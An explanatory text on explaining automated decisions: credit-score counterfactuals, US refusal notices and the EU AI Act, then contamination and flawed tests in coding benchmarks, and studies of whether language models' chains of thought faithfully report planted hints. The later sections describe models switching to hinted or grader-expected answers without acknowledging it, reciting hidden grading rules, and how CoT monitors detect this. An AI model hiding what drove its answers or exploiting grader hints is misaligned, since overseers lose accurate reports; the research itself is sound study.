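An applicant is 32, has lived at her address for two years and has one unpaid bill on record. Her score is 300 + 96 + 20 − 40 = 376, which is 24 points too low. Any of three changes would have been enough:

| Change | New score |
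|---|---|
| No unpaid bill | 416 |
| 4.4 years at her address instead of 2 | 400 |
| Aged 40 instead of 32 | 400 |

If the bill belongs to someone else, she can see from the first row that correcting the record would change the result. She can't change the fact in the third row, but it shows her that the score depends on age, which she may want to challenge.

To decide which change is smallest, the program needs to compare years with bills. One method divides each change by the amount that the feature typically varies between people. If age typically varies by 12 years and time at an address by 4 years, the 8-year change in age counts as 8/12, or 0.67, and the 2.4-year change in time at an address counts as 2.4/4, or 0.6, so the program reports the address. If time at an address typically varied by only 3 years, that change would count as 0.8, and the program would report age instead. The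 applicant would receive a different explanation for the same refusal, so a company could choose the measure that gave the explanation most convenient for it. Listing several changes makes it harder to do this.

Each row also changes only one fact, but in life facts rarely change one at a time. No row shows the applicant's score in two years, when she will be 34 and will have spent four years at her address. If nothing else changes, she will score 402 and pass, with the unpaid bill still on her record.

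Counterfactuals reveal less than the formula does, but they can still reveal part of it. Here, either 2.4 more years at an address or 8 more years of age would add the missing 24 points, so a competitor could work out that one year at an address counts as much as 3⅓ years of age.

### What the explanation leaves out

A counterfactual can be accurate even if the score is useless for predicting unpaid bills. Suppose that in one city, 6% of people who moved recently fail to pay their phone bills, compared with 2% of people who have stayed put. In another city, the figure is 4% for both groups. Time at an address helps predict unpaid bills only in the first city, but in either city the company could truthfully tell the applicant that another 2.4 years at her address would have got her the contract.

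To find out whether a score predicts anything, someone has to compare many customers' scores with what those customers later paid. Even the expert's list would not have allowed this, because it contained other people's scores but not their payment records. It could have shown whether Dun & Bradstreet applied one rule consistently, but not whether the rule worked. The GDPR right to check one's data doesn't allow the comparison either, because it covers facts about the person, such as an address, and not the quality of the prediction.

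A phone company can't fully measure a score's accuracy from its own records, because it never learns whether the customers it refused would have paid. If it accepts only people with at least 400 points, it has no payment records for anyone below that mark, the people whose refusals it must justify. Smart Check's training data had a similar gap. The company could solve the problem by accepting a small random sample of low scorers. Unlike sending pneumonia patients home at random, this would risk only some unpaid bills of €10 a month.

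### American notices of refusal

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons, which the lender gives in an *adverse action notice*. Under the detailed rules in Regulation B, the lender can't just state that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose that, in the invented score above, those people average 105 points for age, 35 for time at their address and −40 for unpaid bills.

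| Factor | Applicant | Average of people who just pass | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 96 | 105 | 9 |
| Time at address | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Unpaid bills | −40 | −40 | 0 |

The notice would give her short time at the address as the main reason. It would not mention the unpaid bill, although removing the bill would have changed the result. The notice and this counterfactual are both faithful explanations, but the notice shows where she differs from people who passed, while the counterfactual shows what would have been enough for her to pass. For more complex models, lenders can use SHAP values to choose the reasons.

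The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, said in guidance issued in 2022 and 2023 that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. This duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain even if the CFPB withdrew the guidance.

In April 2026 the CFPB published major changes to Regulation B, which took effect on 21 July. PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal* reports that they concern discouraging people from applying, special credit programmes, and *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. The changes do not cover notices of refusal.

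The new rule states that the Act does not make lenders liable for disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the CFPB had already stopped looking for disparate impact and was focusing on evidence of intentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it remains unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the Act.

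American applicants therefore still have a right to individual reasons, but the federal agency no longer looks for bias against groups, which individual reasons can't reveal. A lender whose model had a bias like Smart Check's could give every refused applicant an accurate list of reasons, and none of them would learn that the model refused people like them more often.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

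The EU's 2024 AI Act contains another right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

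Article 86 can cover cases that the GDPR misses. If a loan officer refuses a loan after considering an AI system's score along with other evidence, the decision is not based solely on automated processing, but it may still be based on the system's output. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, so it would probably add little for someone in CK's position.

It is uncertain whether people can use this right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the main rules for this class of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, which sets out the right to an explanation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Read literally,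 the law has therefore given people this right since then.

A company could dispute that reading by arguing that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. It could also point out that the amended Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, exempts older systems unless their design changes significantly. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not include Article 86 among the rules that authorities began to enforce in August 2026. For now, a person refused by a fully automated system has a safer claim under the GDPR.

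The penalties for violating Article 86 are also less certain than those for other duties. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the Act's list of violations that can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and Article 86 is not on it. Each member state must still set penalties for any violation of the Act.

### Legal duties on accuracy

Article 15 of the AI Act, which is unrelated to Article 15 of the GDPR, covers accuracy, which an explanation leaves out. A high-risk system must have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life, and the provider must state that level in the instructions for use. Other articles in the same chapter require testing before release and sufficiently representative data. If such rules had applied to Smart Check, the city would have had to consider whether past investigations represented ordinary welfare applicants.

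These duties fall mainly on the system's developer, and the information goes to regulators and the organisations that use the system. A refused applicant might learn under Article 86 that her time at an address counted against her, but neither article entitles her to know how often the score is wrong. The stated accuracy could also mislead an organisation that uses the system, because plain accuracy looks high when few customers fail to pay.

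The EU has postponed the accuracy rules, among others, to December 2027, saying that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that puts a system on the market before then can keep selling and using the same design without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but the exemption for private companies has no end date. The exemption also discourages companies from redesigning inaccurate old models, because a redesigned model may have to meet every requirement.

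Read literally, Article 86 gave Europeans a right to an explanation of these systems 16 months before the Act required anyone to show that a new system was accurate.

### Whether the company can explain the decision

A right to an explanation is of little use if the company doesn't know how its system reached the decision. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), argue that companies often don't know. A single decision can depend on a model from one supplier, data from another and business rules the company wrote itself. Companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not which version of the model they used or which thresholds applied. If the supplier later updates the model, the company may be unable to reconstruct an old decision.

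Suppose that, after refusing the applicant, the company raises the invented score's penalty for an unpaid bill from 40 points to 60. If she then asks for an explanation and the company uses the new formula, her score will be 356 instead of 376. The company will tell her that she needed 6.4 years at her address. That is true of the current formula, but 4.4 years would have been enough when the company made the decision she is contesting.

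CK's case supports this criticism only in part. She received information that didn't match the assessment behind the refusal, but Dun & Bradstreet argued that the logic was secret, not that it had lost the records. The SCHUFA ruling also reduces the problem for credit scores, because it places the duty to explain on the agency that calculates them. The criticism applies more strongly to Article 86, which places the duty on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that has bought a model from a supplier.

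Missing records are also partly a company's choice, because it can save the inputs, model version and threshold for every decision and require its suppliers to tell it about updates. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but that rule has also been postponed. By combining the records it saves with data on later payments, the company could check how accurate each version of its model was for the customers it accepted.

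## Coding benchmarks and what a high score proves

A company choosing an AI programming tool rarely has records of how well the tool works on its own code, so it often relies on public scores from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of problems on which developers compare their models. The best-known benchmark for programming is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software. It tests *language models*, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and code and produce more of both. Many of these models are commercial products, but their benchmark scores come from experiments, not from customers' use.

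In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) writes that SWE-bench Verified scores regularly appear in launch announcements, sales presentations and executive briefings. OpenAI released the 500-problem benchmark in August 2024. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

### How OpenAI built and graded the test

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects written in Python. Volunteers on such projects report faults on GitHub, and whoever fixes one usually adds tests to confirm the fix. Each SWE-bench task gives a model a fault report and the project's code from before the fix. The model edits the code without seeing the tests.

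A grading program then runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the model has fixed the fault. The second group passed both before and after, so it shows whether the model has broken something else. The model must pass every test in both groups.

Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In one, the tests required a warning with exact wording that the issue report never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three people rated each task, and OpenAI removed any task that drew even one serious objection, which eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. The 500 tasks that OpenAI chose from the rest were mostly small. The programmers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

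OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, and a co-creator of SWE-bench later reported a best score of 93.9% in the forum thread *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. OpenAI had warned when the benchmark launched that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks.

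### Why OpenAI abandoned it

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the fault report. In another, the report described one fault but the tests checked the fixes for three.

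OpenAI picked these tasks because o3 often failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks alone are 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group runs the test, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

The other reason was contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One of these required a new setting called "edit_only", which the report did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 noted that this setting was introduced in Django, the web software the task involved, around version 4.1. Models' written reasoning doesn't always reflect how they reached an answer, but in this case it included a fact that the task had not supplied.

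OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix when given only the task's ID. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized or how many points this added to its score.

The two faults make each other worse. A capable model will usually fail a test that requires an unstated name, unless it remembers the fix. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, no model could score above 83.6% without it, and a score of 93.9% would include about 50 of those tasks. This doesn't prove that the top model had memorised the fixes, because a good programmer can sometimes guess a name from the project's conventions, but it does make the last ten points or so poor evidence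 of programming skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for a single space but whose hidden test required two.

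The ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the answer from the project's version history. This is leakage but not contamination, since the models found the answer during the test. Epoch AI prevents it on SWE-bench Verified by deleting later changes from that history and blocking internet access.

### How luck can produce the same score as contamination

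A benchmark can also overstate a model's ability when nobody has seen the answers. Developers compare many models on the same tasks and keep the best, and some of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose that 100 models are equally good and each has a 50% chance of solving any task. On 500 tasks, the standard deviation of a model's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points

The highest of 100 independent scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 2.24 percentage points, the winner will score about 50 + 2.5 × 2.24 = 55.6%, although its expected score on a new set of tasks is still 50%.

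A contaminated model can get the same result. If it has memorized the fixes for 56 tasks and solves half of the other 444, it passes 278 of 500, which is also 55.6%. It would also drop to 50% on new tasks. A fresh test can therefore show that a score was too high without showing why.

The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent and that all the tasks are equally hard. Real models tend to succeed on the same tasks. If every model solved half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average would still be 50%, but the best of 100 would score only about 53.4%.

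Luck of this size can't explain a rise from 33% to 81%, but it can determine which of several models with similar scores comes first, since the standard deviation is still 1.8 points at an accuracy of 80%. Companies make the same kind of selection when they try many versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a public benchmark. The benchmark then serves as validation data, even if the company calls it a test. This is the "community-wide overfitting" that reviewers of the COVID-19 models warned about.

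*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) measured how the choice of exam items affected the scores of a small model that learned from problems it had set itself. The first round of training seemed to help on the original exam, whose items had been chosen using the starting model's answers. The researchers then drew up a new exam of 2,340 programs without using those answers. The starting model solved 8.3% and the models from the first round solved 8.7%, a difference well within chance. The first-round models failed on 37% of the items the starting model had solved and solved 4% of those it had failed, so an exam weighted towards the starting model's failures would have shown mainly the gains. Later rounds brought a real improvement, to 16.7%.

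### What happens on new or altered tasks

Researchers were using fresh tests to look for these effects before coding agents existed. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new pictures for ImageNet, an image benchmark on which developers had competed for years. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and improvements on the old pictures corresponded to even larger improvements on the new ones. If years of selection had fitted the models to the old pictures, the most recent winners should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell probably because the new pictures were slightly harder.

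In 2024, researchers did the same for school mathematics with GSM1k, a set of newly written problems that matched an older benchmark, GSM8K. Some families of models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems than on the old ones, while the scores of the leading models of the time fell little. Models that could more readily reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests contamination.

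The newest comparable results come from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026), which reruns MaxxBench. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and slightly changes the requirements or the starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

A score can drop like this without contamination if developers trained the model on problems that resemble the benchmark or tuned it to the benchmark's format. The altered tasks may also be harder than the originals. To rule that out, researchers would have to make the same kind of alteration to tasks the models can't have seen.

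In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) included a control in which they disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the fault reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it to do the same thing differently, but kept the faults and tests the same.

| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
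| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination, so its drop isn't comparable with the other models' drops. None of the four models is among the strongest now available.

For the control, GPT-5.4-mini attempted 110 tasks newer than the model and solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder to solve. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model that solved only about 19 tasks. If its score had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

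Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, while rewording the reports made almost no difference. With unfamiliar names, the models took far longer to find the right part of the code. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 but arrived at the same fix. Some of what the disguise removes is therefore ordinary expertise. A programmer who already knows their way around Django's code is more useful to a company that uses Django. That knowledge doesn't help with a company's private software, so scores on famous projects will tend to overstate how well a model does on private code.

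There is also more direct evidence of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested whether Kimi K3.1 Pro had learned grading rules that were missing from the task instructions in another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gives no limits for the voices. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A model could have learned typical ranges from music textbooks, so the comparison with its predecessor, Kimi K3, is stronger evidence. An automated judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, and Kimi K3 did so on 1.

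### Whether contamination changes the ranking

Buyers mostly use benchmarks to compare models, and if contamination raised every score equally, the order would stay the same. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 models on original and paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. However, those models date from around 2024 or earlier, and the result holds only when contamination is similar across models.

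Very uneven contamination can change how models rank. *CoEval* (2026) trained a tiny model to memorise 200 public science questions. It scored 100% on them, while the much stronger GPT-4o-mini scored 84.5%. On fresh questions, GPT-4o-mini led by 81% to 74%.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that contamination varied widely among four *base models*, which are trained on text but not yet trained further to be assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, and reproduced a misspelling from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the whole question and its reference answer matched. They marked every leaked question wrong and recalculated the scores over 20 benchmarks. ERNIE's average fell from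 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last, while two of the other models lost less than two points.

Marking a leaked question wrong assumes that the model could not have answered it correctly without having seen it before. The last column shows ERNIE's accuracy on the remaining questions alone, calculated from the published figures.

| Test | Questions leaked | Original score | Leaked questions marked wrong | Remaining questions only |
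|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did almost as well as before on the questions it did not recite. A model doesn't reproduce everything it has learned, so ERNIE may have seen those questions too, and the scores in the last column could be too high. Those in the column before it are almost certainly too low. The recitations are strong evidence that the tests were in ERNIE's training data, but only a fresh test could establish that it is the weakest of the four models.

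### Grading whether a maintainer would accept the change

Even a fresh benchmark can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. A project's *maintainers*, the programmers who decide which changes to accept, care about more than whether the tests pass. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who wrote each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the fault.

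Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those. After METR adjusted for this, approval rates for the agents' changes were still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after comments. Memorisation and luck do not explain the gap, and new tasks with the same kind of automatic grading would not close it.

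The coding company Cognition designed its FrontierCode benchmarks around whether a project's maintainers would accept a submission. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what they would accept. A submission that fails any essential requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the requirements it meets.

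Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) adds larger tasks and stricter requirements, including some that are not stated in the instructions. For example, if a report describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in nearby code, a thorough agent should fix both. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally adopted, so memorising the original may not be enough to pass.

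Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the benchmark's previous version. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These are averages of weighted scores, so they don't mean that maintainers would accept about half of the changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell much further than Opus, from 43.9% to 19.3%, but the new tasks are harder, so the drop isn't evidence that it had overfitted the old version. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in what the benchmark measures.

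FrontierCode's projects are public, and future models may train on them. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids this problem by using private code licensed from companies. The best agent solved 38.8%, but the benchmark has only ten tasks, so one unusual task can move a score by up to ten points. Outsiders also can't inspect private tasks for the kinds of flaws OpenAI found in public ones. Ganhotra proposes that every published score, including those on companies' internal benchmarks, come with an audit of the tasks, a list of any hidden requirements and the results of checks for leakage.

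### Open problems and ordinary work

Contamination can't account for everything that current models do. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to a report in The Decoder that month. The model could not have memorised the answer, because nobody knew it. It may have drawn on techniques from its training data, as mathematicians draw on what they have read, but it had to combine them to solve a new problem. AI systems have since solved several other famous problems.

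These results are better evidence of generalisation than any benchmark score, and they make it implausible that high coding scores come from recall alone. They show what a model can do at its best, but a customer needs to know how often it will succeed on a routine request. A model can be very strong on one measure and mediocre on the other.

One reason is that researchers who can reliably check proofs can discard the failed attempts and publish the success. If a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). A customer who asks the same system for one answer has a 1% chance of getting a correct one. Reports of solved problems also rarely state how many other problems the system tried and failed to solve, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

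Ordinary programming often lacks a complete check as well. A proof is finished when every step is valid, but a change to a billing system can pass all its tests and still break an unwritten rule that everyone in the company knows. FrontierCode includes unstated requirements in an attempt to measure this, and the best models still lose about half the available marks.

A company can learn more by testing an agent on its own work, much as hospitals had to test the Epic sepsis alarm on their own patients. It could take 50 jobs that its programmers finished after the model's release, have the agent attempt each one, and ask the people who normally approve changes to judge the results without knowing who wrote them. If they accept 30, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate runs from about 46% to 72%. This estimate is much less precise than a score on 500 public tasks, but it measures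 success on the company's code by its own standards.

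## Language models that explain their own answers

A coding agent can explain why it changed a program, and a chatbot will give reasons for almost any answer if asked. This seems to solve the problem of explanation, because the reasons come in ordinary sentences, without a separate method such as SHAP, and the user can ask follow-up questions.

The reason a language model gives for an answer may not be what produced the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a model learns to explain a task by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to perform the task through a different process. Its explanations therefore tend to sound plausible whether or not they describe how it reached its answer.

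A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer can therefore affect the answer, but an explanation that a user requests afterward can't. *Chain of thought* is step-by-step reasoning written before the final answer. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought, which improves their answers to hard questions.

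Many researchers treat a language model's chain of thought as an explanation of the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that used chain of thought (244 of 1,000) also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

### Planting a hint in the question

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues tested whether chains of thought mention what influenced the answer. They added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the cues regularly changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

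Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

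The result is a faithfulness rate:

faithfulness rate = switches that acknowledge the hint / all switches to the hinted option

Young gives the Anthropic team's rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

A model doesn't always give the same answer twice, so some switches would have happened without the hint. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 20 of 100 questions, would have switched on 4 of those by chance, and mentions the hint in 8 of the 20. The raw rate of mentioning the hint is 8/20, or 40%. The rate among the switches that the hint caused is 8/16, or 50%. The Anthropic team adjusted its figures for chance.

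Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times when given one of the five kinds of hint that added text to the question.

| What the hint claimed | Switches | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
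| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The models' rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted them poorly.

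Users who read only the final answer, as many do, can miss an influence that the chain of thought reveals. With a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers normally leave out most of the reasoning, so the gap doesn't show that the models omit hints in particular.

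### Who decides whether a chain of thought is faithful

Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost twice the Anthropic team's figure for the same model. Young offers several possible reasons, including more explicit hints, updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had an automated research system repeat the test with the original wording of the hints. The results, in *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, suggest that the standard for judging whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint matters more than the hint's wording. The judge is usually another language model. When Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, DeepSeek-R1 again seemed far more faithful than the Anthropic team had reported. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same chains of thought, DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate came close to the original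 figure.

One of the disputed cases shows why judges disagree. The question was about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin although she understands that she will die without it. The hint was grading code that accepted only a wrong answer, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In its chain of thought, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly concluded that doctors should respect the refusal, but it kept returning to the code. Its final response recommended the guardian and gave medical and legal reasons, without mentioning the code or its earlier conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8 classed this as faithful because the chain of thought mentioned the code and appeared to rely on it. Claude 3 Opus classed it as unfaithful because the chain of thought had argued against using the code.

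The Redwood study also covered newer models, 30 in all, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had stopped relying on such tests because its recent models seemed to use hints too rarely, but every model in the study still followed some of them. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful.

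OpenAI and Google show outsiders only a summary of the chain of thought, as does Anthropic for its latest models, and a summary may omit a hint that the full text mentions. Such omissions don't easily explain the decline from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, since the researchers had only summaries for both, but OpenAI may have changed how it summarises.

All 30 models were less likely to acknowledge a correct hint than a wrong one. The median difference was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without help. Tests that use only wrong hints, such as Young's, may therefore overstate how often models acknowledge a user's suggestion when it is correct.

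### When a model has to reason in writing

A hint that states the answer is so easy to use that a model can follow it without writing anything about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that tests with such hints reveal little about harder tasks, for which a model needs its chain of thought.

To test this, METR gave three models clues to open-ended mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten previous attempts, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles that took several steps to solve. METR classed a clue as needing a chain of thought if the model almost never solved it when made to answer immediately. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps it took to solve it.

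This is strong evidence, but it uses a generous definition of faithfulness. A chain of thought passed if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of working it out. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and adding 7, it passes because the arithmetic is there, even though the dream is a false account of where the numbers came from. When METR required models to acknowledge the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The models also ignored most clues until an unusual prompt pushed them to use one.

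Someone monitoring a model may care more about detecting that it used a clue than about getting a complete account of its reasoning. METR had another language model read each chain of thought without seeing the clue. That model detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. As with the sepsis alarms, the detector's value depends on how common the behaviour is. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch 99 of them and raise about 376 false alarms, so about 21% of its alarms would be correct.

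Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, compared easy and hard hints on 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. One hard hint numbered the letters from A = 0 and gave the answer as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, so the remainder is 2 and the answer is C. With easy hints, models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint up to 38 percentage points more often than they chose it with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the largest increase. With hard hints, the increase was at most 5 points.

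The models may have ignored hard hints because they couldn't solve them or because they were less inclined to use them, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Which tasks count as hard also depends on the model. Most of the models needed a chain of thought to multiply numbers of several digits, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, they may be able to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Dhoot found that models usually wrote out their reasoning even when they could have solved the hint without doing so, but later models may not do the same.

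### What an unmentioned influence does to the reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can omit a hint and still be faithful. The objection has some force, since a short text can't list everything that affected a large network, and the reasoning it contains may still have contributed to the answer.

Researchers can check in several ways whether a model used its written reasoning to reach its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests that insert mistakes into a chain of thought or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning.

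In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used a more precise method on 40 questions for which a hint had changed a model's answers. For each question, they took a chain of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it and cut it off after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. They gave the same model the question without the hint, along with each fragment, and had it finish the reasoning 100 times per fragment.

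The longer the fragment, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to bring up and whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. It must be enough to determine the answer, changing it must change the answer, and it must not leave out anything in the prompt that affected the answer. The reasoning in Macar's experiment helped produce the answers, but it failed the last condition.

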